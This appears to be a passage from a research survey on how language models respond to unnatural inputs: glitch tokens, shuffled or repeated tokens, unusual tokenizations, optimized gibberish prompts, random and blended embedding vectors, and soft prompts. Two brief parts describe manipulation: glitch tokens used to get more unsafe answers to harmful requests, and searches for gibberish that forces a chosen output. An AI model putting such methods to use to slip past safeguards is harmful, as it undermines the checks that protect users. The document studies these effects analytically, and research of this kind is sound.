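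Tang and colleagues tested this on a large scale. They first deleted the BPE rule that produces each glitch token, so that the tokenizer stopped one merge earlier. This fixed 37 per cent of the glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 41 per cent in Qwen3.8-27B, but also changed how the tokenizer split longer strings. In Qwen, deleting the rule for "rastructure" broke "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model then failed on a word it had handled before. In Llama, the deletions fixed about 8,100 tokens and broke about 10,300.

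To avoid this damage, GlitchPatch leaves the tokenizer alone and replaces only the glitch token. It looks for other ways to divide the string into normal tokens, including divisions that BPE would never produce. For each glitch token, it ranks the candidates by how often their parts fail short tests, tries the best eight in full prompts, and accepts the best of these only if it passes a separate set of prompts. This fixed 85 per cent of glitch tokens in Llama, 87.5 per cent in Qwen, and 85 per cent on average over the ten models, without changing any weights.

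The search tries several candidates and chooses among them using tasks like those in the final test, which raises the success rate. But when Tang and colleagues tried only the top-ranked candidate in Qwen, the rate was still 72 per cent. The result also doesn't depend on the questionable counting task, since the split found by the search fixed an average of 82 per cent of the tokens that the model had failed to repeat.

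Another concern is that shorter pieces might make spelling and counting easier even for words with well-trained tokens. The broken "Infrastructure" suggests that splitting doesn't always help, and so does a test with single characters or bytes. These should make spelling easiest, but they fixed only about half of the glitch tokens in the three models tested, even with no limit on length.

The most direct evidence that a poor vector at one position worsens predictions at later positions comes from a task without spelling or counting. Tang and colleagues had another model write passages that each contained a glitch token's string, then measured the loss on the 32 tokens after the string. Those 32 tokens are the same whether or not GlitchPatch splits the string. Splitting it lowered the loss by 3.8 per cent on average. Splitting ordinary tokens in the same way would show whether splitting itself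 contributes to the gain.

Splitting glitch tokens with GlitchPatch also raised five models' accuracy on practical tasks (answering questions about named things, copying sentences and completing code) from 45 to 68 per cent. Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into harmful requests and found that splitting them reduced the share of unsafe answers from 23.4 to 6.1 per cent.

For many glitch tokens, then, the model already has what it needs to process the string. This fits the explanation that the token's vector is under-trained, but training may still have used the vector. A token that the model learned mainly as part of one fixed phrase could fail in the same way.

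### What happens inside the model

In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared the internal computations for glitch tokens and normal ones. They asked Llama-2-7b-chat to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens, and it failed on 6,425. They then recorded the attention weights and the values inside the MLPs for these glitch tokens and for an equal number of normal ones.

Attention weights were mostly low and smoothly distributed for normal tokens but more scattered for glitch tokens. In a two-dimensional projection, the MLP values for normal tokens formed a dense cluster, while those for glitch tokens spread out widely. Qwen-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct showed similar differences, although typical attention values varied between models.

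The differences in Llama were largest in layers 19 to 31 of 32. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the disturbance starts small and grows as it passes through the network. For the MLP values, part of this growth could reflect scale, since activations tend to get larger in later layers. Attention weights always lie between 0 and 1, so scale can't explain the growth in their differences in the same way. But the model also answers correctly in one group and wrongly in the other, and one would expect a difference in the coming answer to appear in late layers.

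The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of an under-trained vector from the effect of an unusual string. Only 20 tokens in Llama 2 7B meet Land and Bartolo's stricter standard, so most of the 6,425 tokens are probably not under-trained in the narrow sense. Recording the activations for the same string, encoded once as a single token and once as several, would keep the text constant.

Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize glitch tokens from the activations they produce. It found 64 per cent of them on average across five models. Its precision was 100 per cent only because the procedure rechecks every suspected token with the same repetition task that defines a glitch. The classifier missed the remaining glitch tokens, so a token the model can't repeat doesn't always produce activations that the classifier can recognize as unusual.

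They also tried to repair glitch tokens by changing activations in selected layers. They raised the activations of MLP neurons that are active for almost all normal tokens and reduced those of neurons that are inactive for all normal tokens. They report that this fixed 50 per cent of glitch tokens on average. When Tang and colleagues tested the method on their ten models and three tasks, it fixed 25 per cent, while replacing the input vectors fixed 85 per cent. Making a few neurons' activations look normal apparently restores less of the missing information than giving the model familiar tokens at the start.

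## Responses to gibberish and other unnatural token sequences

A prompt can be unusual because it contains a glitch token, for which the model has a poor vector, or because its tokens are all well trained but form a sequence that human writing would not produce. Tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary form meaningful text only by accident. Shuffled text has the words of a real passage in scrambled order, and some prompts just repeat one token. Ordinary text can also be split into different tokens from those the tokenizer would normally produce. Optimized gibberish looks random, but a search program has selected its tokens to make the model produce a particular output.

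### Random tokens and shuffled text

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, write that chat models typically reply to a random string by saying it makes no sense. They give no figures for how often this happens, but they measured how improbable such strings are under the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The average negative log probability per token was 11.6 for random strings and 4.1 for natural prompts. If these are natural logarithms, as their formula suggests, a model that had learned nothing and gave all 32,000 tokens the same probability would score 10.4. Llama 2 therefore predicts random text worse than such a model, because training has moved probability towards tokens that would make sense.

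Language models can still use some of the information in shuffled text. For *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wrote short passages about invented things, so that models couldn't answer questions about them from memory. They shuffled the words, inserted special characters, and asked an ordinary question about each passage. Five models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, averaged 98 per cent correct answers with the original passages and 54 per cent with the shuffled ones. On simple arithmetic word problems, the average fell from 88 to 27 per cent. The drop may be larger because solving a word problem requires knowing who has how many of what, while a question about one fact may need only the right word from the passage.

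Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, used a stricter test, in which the model had to continue a text exactly as before. They removed as many tokens as they could from Wikipedia passages without changing Pythia-6.9B's continuation, then shuffled the rest. The new continuations shared almost no word sequences with the old ones, scoring 0.02 on BLEU, which measures this overlap from 0 to 1. Keeping the last token in place raised the score only to 0.03. Shuffling can therefore leave the facts in a text recoverable even though it changes the model's continuation almost completely.

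### Repeated tokens

When a user asks them to repeat one word many times, several chat models, including early versions of ChatGPT, eventually stop repeating it and produce unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this failure to the way models treat the first token of a text.

In most layers, the first token receives a very large share of the attention, whatever that token is, so researchers call it an attention sink. Attention weights have to sum to one, and the sink seems to absorb the weight that a head doesn't need elsewhere. Yona and colleagues found that Llama 2 creates the sink in two steps. The first attention layer marks the first token, so that a single neuron in the following MLP can distinguish it perfectly from later tokens. A few "sink neurons" in an early layer then respond to the mark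 by adding a very long vector to the residual stream at that position, which attracts attention in later layers.

The marking step fails on repeated tokens. The Llama models use rotary position encoding, which changes the attention weights according to position but leaves the value vectors that attention averages unchanged. The first token of a text can attend only to itself, so it receives its own value vector v. Now suppose a prefix of k tokens comes before n copies of the token. The last copy receives

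w₁v₁ + … + w_k v_k + (1 − w₁ − … − w_k) v,

where v₁ to v_k are the value vectors of the prefix and w₁ to w_k their attention weights. As n grows, the weights on the prefix shrink towards zero and the result approaches v. If all weights were equal, a prefix of 5 tokens before 500 copies would contribute only about 1 per cent. The first attention layer then gives the last copy almost the same output as it would give a first token.

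Yona and colleagues prove that this continues through the whole network. As n goes to infinity, the activation at the last copy converges to the activation of the same token alone. The distance between them shrinks without reaching zero, so this is consistent with the result that different prompts almost surely give different activations. The theorem requires that positions affect only queries and keys, so it doesn't cover GPT-2, whose position vectors also affect the values.

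In Llama 2, the output of the first attention layer came close to its limit within 500 repetitions of words such as "cat" and "the". The activations at the repeated tokens also grew to about the length normally found only at the start of a text. When Yona and colleagues switched off the sink neurons, the activations became much shorter in both places, which shows that the same neurons make them long. They found similar patterns in Llama 1, Llama 3 and Mistral. Runs of similar but not identical tokens can cause the same problem. Yona and colleagues report that a patch aimed at this mechanism fixes the problem without reducing general performance.

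The activations produced by a repeated token are thus unusual only in a limited sense. An activation close to that of a first token is natural at position 1, but one text does not normally produce hundreds of them. A density model that scores one activation at a time, like those described earlier, could miss the problem.

### Ordinary text in unusual tokens

Researchers can split ordinary words, as well as glitch tokens, differently from how the tokenizer would. They call the tokenizer's own split of a text its canonical tokenization, and models are rarely or never trained on any other.

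*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, with the text split into tokens in two unusual ways. One split was chosen at random from all the ways of dividing the canonical tokens further, and the other made each character its own token. The table shows the share of its normal score that each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Random split | Single characters |
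|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These percentages make the weaker results look better than they are, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. On one set of science questions, OLMo 2's accuracy fell from 77.0 to 32.4 per cent when its input was split into single characters. That is 42 per cent of its normal score, but guessing among four answers would give an accuracy of about 25 per cent. Above that level, OLMo 2 kept only about a seventh of its performance. Subtracting the guessing score makes little difference for Qwen, which fell from 86.4 to 83.8 per cent on the same questions.

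Performance also fell gradually as Zheng and colleagues made the splits finer, without the sudden drop one might expect if the natural region had a sharp edge.

Some unusual splits gave better results than the tokenizer's usual ones. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so it divides 1000000 into "100", "000" and "0". Grouping from the right gives "1", "000" and "000", which keeps thousands and millions in separate tokens. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5 to 70.2 per cent. Splitting code into single characters raised the model's accuracy at choosing the right description of a program from 68.6 to 82.9 per cent.

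By contrast, the base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1, which have no instruction tuning, produced garbled text such as "I aam glade tio hear" when given a request split into single characters. Yet the base version of Llama could usually identify the words. When Zheng and colleagues asked it to repeat an oddly split word, it did so correctly 90.8 per cent of the time, compared with 92.0 per cent for the instruction-tuned version. They also showed both versions a real misspelling in normal tokens and a correctly spelled word in unusual ones, and asked which was misspelled. The two versions scored 48.2 and 55.8 per cent, close to chance.

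Zheng and colleagues conclude that the base and tuned versions both recognize the words but treat them as misspelled. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it adds misspellings of its own, while a tuned model gives a fluent answer to a badly written request. The spelling test alone is weak evidence, because a model that is bad at the task could also score near chance.

A tuning experiment with Llama 3.2 1B supports the explanation better. After normal instruction tuning, 79 per cent of the words in the model's answers to single-character requests were common English words. This fell to 7 per cent when Zheng and colleagues removed the formatting that separates request from answer, and to 18 per cent when they kept the formatting but used the beginning of each answer as the "request". To answer mostly in common English words, the model therefore needed training on requests and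 answers as separate texts with a marked boundary between them. So incoherent output doesn't prove that a model failed to process an unnatural input, because the model may have processed the input well and imitated its oddness.

### Gibberish that produces a chosen text

A search program makes optimized gibberish by repeatedly replacing tokens in a string and keeping the changes that make a chosen output more probable. Cherepanova and Zou used such a program to find 20-token strings that would make Llama 2 and Vicuna, a chat model based on Llama, write a given sentence. They took 200 target sentences from each of several sources and counted a string as successful only if the model's most probable output contained the exact target.

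| Model | Wikipedia sentences | News headlines | Work emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 66% | 40% | 35% |
| Vicuna 13B | 71% | 44% | 35% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| Llama 2 13B | 30% | 13% | 13% |

The success rate fell sharply as the target got longer. For targets of up to 10 tokens, it was 91 per cent in the smaller Vicuna and 71 per cent in the smaller Llama. For targets of more than 22 tokens, it was below 20 per cent in Vicuna and below 10 per cent in Llama. Lengthening the gibberish to 30 tokens raised Llama's rate for Wikipedia sentences from 40 to 67 per cent. When the target was itself a random string, the search succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. Gibberish can therefore make these models produce many ordinary sentences, but rarely improbable text.

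Requiring an exact match also hides partial successes. One string was meant to make Vicuna describe *Moskva* as an album by the Russian pop group Glukoza. The model produced most of the intended sentence but attributed an album of that name to another Russian band, Glintshake.

The strings were about as improbable as random tokens under Llama 2, with an average negative log probability of 11.7 per token, but they had some structure. Strings for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", although none of the target sentences did, and strings for headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". On average, about two of a string's 20 tokens also occurred in the target sentence. The number of shared tokens had no significant relation to success, however, so copying words from the target can't be the whole explanation.

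Optimized gibberish can work better than an ordinary request. Cherepanova and Zou compared successful gibberish strings with an instruction to repeat the target sentence. For Wikipedia sentences, the smaller Llama's average negative log probability per target token was 0.60 after gibberish and 1.9 after the instruction. The instruction worked better for Vicuna, where the averages were 0.26 after gibberish and 0.09 after the instruction. Llama's result may reflect a tendency to start with a polite preface, which would make the target's first word improbable even when the model can follow the instruction.

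### Prompts with the same effect, in other models

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for gibberish that has the same effect as a whole prompt, instead of producing one sentence. They sampled 100 answers to a natural prompt p* from Vicuna 7B and searched for a token sequence p that made those answers as probable as possible. They measured the remaining difference by the KL divergence,

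D = E[log P(y | p*) − log P(y | p)],

where the average E is over answers y to the natural prompt. It is zero if both prompts give every answer the same probability.

For the prompt "Describe the star formation process", the search found a gibberish string ending in "cation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4's guess at the prompt, based on the answers, was "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. With natural logarithms, these divergences mean that a typical answer was about 80 times less probable after the gibberish than after the original prompt, and about 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's question.

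The comparison is less surprising than it looks, because GPT-4 was asked for something slightly different and, unlike the search, could not adjust its string directly to the measure. The search's result beat GPT-4's guess for 92 of 100 prompts when the search started from that guess, but for only 54 when it started from arbitrary tokens. So the best strings often began as readable English and kept parts of it.

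Melamed and colleagues then gave 100 of Vicuna's strings to other models and had GPT-4 rate the answers. A string received the top rating if the answer faithfully responded to the original natural prompt. 
In Vicuna itself, 71 strings received this rating, compared with 75 in Gemini Pro, 62 in GPT-4 and 36 in Claude 3 Haiku. Most of the strings therefore don't depend on a quirk of Vicuna. Readable remnants of the original prompt probably explain much of this transfer. They less easily explain the transfer between Pythia models of different sizes, because those searches began from arbitrary tokens. Strings found in larger Pythia models worked very well in smaller ones, but strings from smaller models transferred less well to larger ones.

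Duan and colleagues optimized for meaning more directly by starting from the shuffled passages described above and searching for strings that two models could translate back into the original passage. The resulting strings looked even less like English than the shuffled passages but were easier for language models to use. The five models that took no part in the search answered 80 per cent of the questions about invented facts from these strings, compared with 54 per cent from the shuffled passages. On the word problems, they reached 54 per cent, compared with 27 per cent.

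### Training on unnatural instructions

If these strings carry the meaning of the original text, a model should be able to learn from them. Duan and colleagues tested this with 1,000 instructions and answers that developers use to turn a base model into an assistant. They had GPT-4 shorten the instructions, converted each one into an unnatural string, and left the answers in normal English. They fine-tuned three base models on the unnatural version and on the shortened originals, then compared the resulting assistants on ordinary requests. GPT-4o judged the answers, with a correction for length. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean both versions worked equally well as training data.

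The last four columns show average accuracy on MixEval, a collection of questions with known answers, after tuning with different kinds of instruction.

| Base model | Win rate, unnatural against natural | Natural | Unnatural | Empty | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 49.78% | 0.557 | 0.547 | 0.516 | 0.499 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.13% | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.582 | 0.526 |
| Llama 3 70B | 52.22% | 0.760 | 0.748 | 0.631 | 0.627 |

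The columns for empty and random instructions are needed to interpret the win rates, because a model can learn a lot about how to behave as an assistant from the answers alone. For Gemma, leaving out the instructions lowered the win rate by only 0.023. The unnatural instructions recovered all of this drop in Gemma, about three quarters of it in Llama 3 8B, and about nine tenths in Llama 3 70B, so they gave the models information that random tokens did not.

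The strings may not preserve everything, despite the equal results on general requests. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that tuning on unnatural versions of mathematical problems did not match tuning on the originals. It did help with new problems in the same unnatural format, of which four models tuned this way solved an average of 31.8 per cent, compared with 20.6 per cent for models tuned on the natural versions. The strings must therefore share patterns that a model can learn, even though they look unsystematic to a reader.

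### Hidden keywords or a separate way of processing

There are two main explanations of why optimized gibberish works. Duan and colleagues argue that models pick out the relevant words, ignore the rest and work out how those words fit together. On this view, models process gibberish much as they process a badly garbled message. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) suggest instead that models have accidentally developed a distinct pathway for unnatural language.

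Kervadec and colleagues compared human-written and machine-generated prompts for retrieving facts from two small models in Meta's 2022 OPT family. A person might ask for a continent with "[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]", where X is a place and Y the answer. A search program found "[X] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough [Y]", which worked better. Across all the kinds of fact tested, human prompts retrieved 28.8 per cent of the answers from the larger model and machine-generated prompts retrieved 46.1 per cent, although the machine-generated prompts had about 75 times the perplexity. The program had tuned each prompt on up to 1,000 examples, so some of the gain could come from favouring common answers.

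The two kinds of prompt activated different MLP neurons. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 between prompts of different kinds (these ranges include soft prompts). A linear classifier could tell the kinds apart at every layer. In the smaller model, neurons typical of human prompts responded to words such as "why" and "really", while those typical of machine-made token prompts often responded to programming terms such as "iterator".

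These differences don't establish a separate pathway. Human prompts for the same fact were near-paraphrases, so they should activate similar neurons. The machine-made prompts also contained more symbols and code fragments, which would activate neurons for symbols and code in any prompt. Only four neurons in each model met the criteria for being typical of machine-made token prompts. A better comparison would use human-written text with similar tokens, such as code or tables. The overlap between human and machine-made prompts was also higher in the larger model, so the separation may weaken with size.

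The evidence for keywords is more direct. Duan and colleagues removed one token at a time from their unnatural word problems and measured how far the final activation moved. Removing words from the original text generally had a larger effect than removing other tokens. The researchers also report that the strings worked much worse when they barred the search from using the original words. These results strongly support the keyword explanation, but they also mean that the "unnatural language" is partly English with noise added.

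They also argue, less convincingly, that the model was working out the correct order of the keywords, because the activations for an unnatural passage and its original became more similar as they added the same question to both. But the comparison presumably used the last position, since activations at earlier positions in these models can't change when more text follows. Texts that end in the same words tend to have similar activations there anyway.

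Rakotonirina and colleagues later analyzed strings of ten tokens in more detail. Each string made Pythia-6.9B produce the same continuation as a passage from Wikipedia. About a fifth of the tokens could be removed without any effect. The last token almost never could, and it usually formed a normal word pair with the first word of the continuation, even though most pairs within the string never occurred in the training data. Some of the other tokens were fillers, which couldn't be removed but which many unrelated tokens could replace. The rest were keywords, which only a few similar tokens could replace, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".

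Changing a keyword sometimes changed the output in a predictable way. Replacing "mushrooms" with "face" in one string changed a phrase about the colour of the mushroom into one about the colour of the face. The model apparently combined the meanings of separate tokens, as it does with normal text.

Natural prompts responded similarly to the same changes. Rakotonirina and colleagues removed an average of 61 per cent of the tokens from the Wikipedia passages without changing the continuation, often leaving something close to a list of words. The last token was again the most important. This suggests that optimized gibberish works through the same mechanisms these models use to process all text.

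But filtering out noise can't explain everything. Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a marker for unknown text and found that this generally changed the output more for gibberish than for natural prompts. Cherepanova and Zou found that removing or replacing one token broke over 70 per cent of their successful strings, and removing all punctuation broke 97 per cent. Their test required an exact match, so a single different word in the output counted as a failure, but the measure that Melamed and colleagues used didn't depend on exact matches. The shuffled passages are also evidence that filtering isn't the full explanation, because they contained all the original words and still worked less well than the optimized strings.

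Most plausibly, then, keywords set the topic and many of the odd-looking tokens adjust the details of the output. Natural language is redundant, so removing one word often does little harm. A search that has to fit everything into 10 or 20 tokens produces a prompt with less redundancy, which makes the prompt fragile even if the model processes it in the normal way.

It is unclear whether gibberish produces activations in a separate region from those of natural text. Cherepanova and Zou made a two-dimensional map of Llama 2's last-layer activations at the end of each prompt, and optimized, random and natural prompts formed separate clusters. However, all the natural prompts used the same instruction to repeat a sentence, which could explain why they clustered. The last-layer activation also determines the next token, so it has to differ between a string that produces a target sentence and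 one that produces a complaint about nonsense. A fairer test would compare earlier layers, using natural prompts in many formats and the same last token in every prompt. Researchers could then test whether any difference reflects a separate pathway by switching off the neurons typical of gibberish and checking whether the model still responds normally to ordinary text with similar tokens.

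## Input vectors that belong to no token

Even a gibberish prompt gives the model only vectors from its embedding table. To input any other vector, a researcher has to overwrite an entry in the table or bypass the table. Ordinary training includes no such vectors, so they might mean nothing to the model. A simple test is to ask the model to define one.

### Definitions of random vectors

mwatkins (2023), in *Mapping the semantic void*, did this with GPT-J. (The author is the Watkins who found glitch tokens with Rumbelow.) Each trial started at the mean of all token embeddings and moved a fixed distance in a random direction. The vector at that point replaced an entry in the embedding table, and GPT-J had to complete the sentence "A typical definition of '…' is", with the new vector between the inner quotation marks. The software picked the most probable token at every step. There were 100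 trials at each of 112 distances, from 0.018 to about 22,000. For comparison, most real tokens are between 0.9 and 1.1 from the mean, and the mean is 1.72 from the origin.

| Distance from the mean | Typical definitions |
|---|---|
| 0 | "a person who is not a member of a group" |
| 0.5 | Members of a group or organization |
| 1 | Mostly group membership, with some about authority, states of being or the ability to do something |
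| 2 to 200 | Much more varied, including small, round, flat or pointed things, holes, animals, cloth, metal, clergy and royalty |
| Above 500 | Members of a group with a common characteristic |

The definitions varied most at distances of 5 to 10. mwatkins described the pattern as a crude and bizarre ontology arranged in layers around the mean and invited readers to explain it.

Later runs on fifteen other open models, including GPT-2, Mistral 7B and several Pythia and OpenLLaMA models, gave similar results. Group membership was again the most common theme. Eight of the sixteen models defined at least one random vector as someone who is not a member of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (the Mormon church). But at very large distances, GPT-2 and the largest Pythia models produced nonsense instead of definitions. The models are also not independent, since GPT-J and Pythia were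 trained on the same text collection, The Pile.

### What a model answers when there is nothing to define

The definitions may reflect the prompt more than the vectors. In a comment on the post, mwatkins reports that a prompt with nothing between the quotation marks produces "A person who is a member of a group", and that the GPT-4 base model gives the same answer. This prompt contains only ordinary tokens, so the answer is probably a default, the most likely start of a dictionary entry when the model has no information about the word.

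The default definition changes with the prompt's wording. When the prompt began "According to the dictionary", the model defined about 90 per cent of the vectors at distance 0.1 as "'to be' or 'to become'". When it named the Oxford English Dictionary, 95 per cent became "'to be' or 'to have'". If the region around the mean had a meaning of its own, such a small change to the prompt should not change the definition from a person to a verb. Glitch tokens can apparently trigger the default definition too, since GPT-3 defined " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "a person who is not a member of the dominant culture".

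Always picking the most probable token makes the definitions look more uniform than the model's predictions are. If "person" has a probability of 20 per cent and every other word has less, all 100 definitions will contain "person". Picking a likely token at each step can also produce an unlikely phrase. For example, "a member of the Church of" has few common continuations, and one of them is the full name of the Mormon church. A reader who raised this objection predicted that random sampling would give a more representative set of definitions. But the token selection method can't explain all the themes, because the GPT-4 base model still defined the empty string as small round objects or objects with holes when it sampled at higher temperatures.

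The theme counts are less reliable than they look in the post's bar charts. mwatkins chose the themes after reading the outputs, then searched for keywords. The search seems to match parts of words, since one keyword is "sin" with a space on each side. If so, "making" would count as royalty because it contains "king", and "whole" would match "hole".

### Distance, direction and length

Other readers objected to the post's explanation of the geometry. mwatkins had first presented the two shells containing the token embeddings as a result of training, but accepted that any off-centre Gaussian cloud would have them. High-dimensional geometry also explains another puzzle in the post, why the definitions vary most at distances of 5 to 10 from the mean and not at 1, where the tokens are. A random point at distance 1 isn't close to any token. If its direction is unrelated to the tokens', it is about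 1.41 from a typical token and only 1 from the mean. Even the unusual tokens very near the mean, such as some glitch tokens, are about 1 away from the random point.

Readers also pointed out that the model normalizes a vector before using it. GPT-J adds no position vector to its inputs, so the first layer uses little more than the direction of μ + ru, where μ is the mean embedding (of length about 1.72), u is a random unit vector and r is the distance from the mean. Since u is nearly perpendicular to μ, the angle between μ + ru and μ is about arctan(r/1.72).

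| Distance r | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle from the mean | 3° | 16° | 30° | 71° | 80° | 89° | 89.8° |

At small distances, every random vector gives the first layer nearly the same input as the mean does, which would explain why the definitions are so similar. Between distances of 10 and 500, the vector's direction hardly changes, yet the definitions become uniform again. Length could explain this, because a very long vector outweighs everything the layers add to it.

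This explanation also fits mwatkins's finding that vectors only 0.05 from the origin already had varied definitions. Normalization would enlarge these vectors, and their random directions would then determine the first layer's input.

mwatkins came to doubt that normalization was the cause, because the empty string gives a similar definition without any unusual vector. But the two explanations are compatible. Normalization may explain why a vector gives the model too little information to identify a word, while the empty string shows how the model answers when it has no such information.

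### How far the meaning of a word extends

There is better evidence that vectors near a token, or in the same direction from the mean, keep its meaning. *Mapping the semantic void II* follows the rays from the mean through the embeddings of ten common words. At the token " broccoli", 0.996 from the mean, GPT-J gave the definition "a vegetable with a green head and a stalk". It kept describing a vegetable or plant out to a distance of 145 and in to about 0.53, where the definition changed to "a person who is a member of the British Royal Family" and then to the usual ones about groups. The results for the other words were similar, with the meaning typically lost at around 0.5 on the inside and between about 120 and 230 on the outside.

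The outer change for " broccoli" happened between 145.396 and 145.440. A gradual change in probabilities can produce such a sudden change in output, because choosing the most probable token switches the output as soon as "person" becomes slightly more probable than a word that leads to a vegetable.

Another experiment added random noise to the embeddings of ten common words. Traces of the words' definitions remained even when the noise was more than four times as long as the token's deviation from the mean. When the noisy vector was then rescaled to the token's original distance from the mean, the traces disappeared much sooner, and little of the definition remained once the vector was at a distance of more than about 1 from the token.

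The results from the rays suggest that a word may become unrecognizable when its own component is too weak compared with the shared mean, whatever the vector's distance from the token. Suppose the token's deviation has length 1, and the noise has length s and is perpendicular to it. Rescaling divides both by √(1 + s²) but leaves the shared mean at full length. With s = 1.6, only 0.53 of the token's deviation remains, which is about where " broccoli" lost its meaning on the ray. The vector is then 0.97 from the token, close to the distance at which the traces disappeared.

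None of this shows that the space far from all tokens has its own content. The posts compare the random vectors with the empty string only informally. A proper control would compare the probability of each definition after a random vector with its probability after an empty string, the mean embedding and an invented word. It would use several prompts, sample at random, and fix the list of themes before anyone read the outputs. It would also vary direction and length separately, for example by holding the angle to the mean at 80 degrees while increasing the length from 2 to 2,000.

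### Blends of two words

Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, measured the probabilities of answers, which can show gradual changes that definitions hide. They replaced a word in a question with a blend of two embeddings, such as

e(t) = (1 − t) e_apples + t e_bananas,

and moved t from 0 to 1. When they asked Llama 3 8B whether the blend was red, the answer changed smoothly from yes to no. When they asked whether it was a fruit, the answer was yes throughout. Asked to repeat the word, the model produced only words related to apples and bananas, so the blend wasn't simply the embedding of some third word.

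Marro and colleagues asked the models for the blend's most common colour. For intermediate values of t, the answer was "green" in Llama 3, Gemma 1 and Mistral, and partly in Gemma 2. They conclude that these models represent a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow.

Simply averaging the model's predictions for the two fruits would give the same result. Suppose its probabilities for the colour of apples are 50 per cent red, 40 per cent green and 10 per cent yellow, and for bananas 50 per cent yellow, 40 per cent green and 10 per cent red. The average is 40 per cent green and 30 per cent each for red and yellow. Green is the most likely colour at the midpoint because it is a strong second choice for both fruits, so the result doesn't require the model to represent an intermediate fruit.

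Marro and colleagues also ran a larger test, asking four yes-or-no questions about each of 50 pairs of things. They checked whether blending the two words ever moved the probability of an answer outside the range between its values for the original words. They excluded about 40 per cent of cases because the two versions of the question had different numbers of tokens. In the rest, the probability left the range by at least 5 percentage points in 21 per cent of cases. Blends therefore sometimes behave unlike either word, but in most cases the answer stays within or close to that range.

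The table gives the results by model. Steepness is the fastest change in an answer's probability along the path, divided by the total range of that probability. If t runs from 0 to 1, a steady change has a steepness of 1. The last column comes from a counting experiment described below.

| Model | Steepness for blends | Blends outside the range | Expected counts reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0 | 32% | 89% |
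| Llama 2 13B | 9.0 | 24% | 83% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5.1 | 22% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.4 | 10% | 85% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 9.3 | 15% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.4 | 23% | 47% |

The average steepness was 6.2, as if the whole change took place in about a sixth of the path. This agrees with the definitions in *Mapping the semantic void II*, which also has GPT-J define points between pairs of tokens. On the way from " radio" to " laundry", the first half of the definitions concerned broadcasting. They then changed to "a place where people go to buy or sell things" and "a place where clothes are washed". The post describes most of these borders between meanings as sharp, but a steep, continuous change in probability would look the same in these definitions. A few definitions combined both words, such as one between " Laos" and " trumpet" that described a kind of trumpet used in the traditional music of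 Laos and Cambodia.

Marro and colleagues also blended Boolean operators, such as AND with OR and AND with XOR. They describe the blends as fuzzy operators, whose answers are best represented by values between true and false. This evidence is weaker than that from the experiments with nouns, because they report only curves for individual cases and the models often answered incorrectly even with the unblended operators.

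### Fractions of a token

A researcher can also keep the ordinary embeddings but change how much each one counts. Marro and colleagues give every token a duration d_s, which is normally 1. The attention weight from position t to token s then becomes

a_s = d_s exp(q_t · k_s / √d) / Σ_j d_j exp(q_t · k_j / √d),

where q_t is the query at position t, k_s is the key of token s, d is the dimension and the sum runs over the tokens that position t can attend to. They also set each token's position to the total duration before it. A token with duration 0.5 thus has half the usual pull on attention and moves the following text along by half a position.

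Researchers gave Llama 3 a sentence containing the word "apple" four times and asked how many fruits it mentioned. As they reduced the duration of the four tokens, the model's answer fell from 4 to 3, 2 and 1. They repeated the test with 200 counting questions and six models. On average, 68 per cent of the expected counts became the most probable answer at some duration, compared with 26 per cent for a model that always gave the same answer. Gemma 1 scored only 35 per cent.

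Marro and colleagues say this is incompatible with the view that the models treat language as discrete. The way attention works makes the result less surprising. Ignoring positions, four identical tokens with duration 0.5 have the same keys, values and total weight as two whole ones, so the text after them receives nearly the same information as it would after "apple apple". Although no prompt can produce the input in this experiment, it may closely resemble ordinary input.

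This explanation doesn't work as well when the shortened items differ. One story said in four separate sentences that Alice bought milk, an apple, a potato and a loaf of bread. Shortening these sentences also made Llama 3 answer with every number from 4 to 1. On 200 tutorials with several steps, the six models reached 61 per cent of the expected counts, compared with 22 per cent for a constant answer. The models may estimate quantity partly from the total attention that the items receive. Shortening unrelated sentences of the same length would test this.

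Arithmetic gave a similar result. When Marro and colleagues shortened the number 13 in "The sum of 24 and 13 is", Llama 2's prediction for the first digit of the answer changed from 3 to 2, as if 13 had become a single digit. In a larger set of sums, this kind of change occurred in 77 to 90 per cent of the usable cases for the five models other than Llama 3, but in only 26 per cent for Llama 3. Llama 3 encodes a two-digit number as one token, so shortening that token can't make the number resemble a one-digit number in the same way.

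### Soft prompts that spell something else

Soft prompts are input vectors chosen for their effect on the model's output, unlike random vectors and blends, which are chosen without regard to it. To train a soft prompt, a researcher freezes the model, places a few vectors before each input and adjusts them until the model performs a task well. A soft prompt of 14 vectors for GPT-2 Large has 17,920 adjustable numbers, since each vector has 1,280 components.

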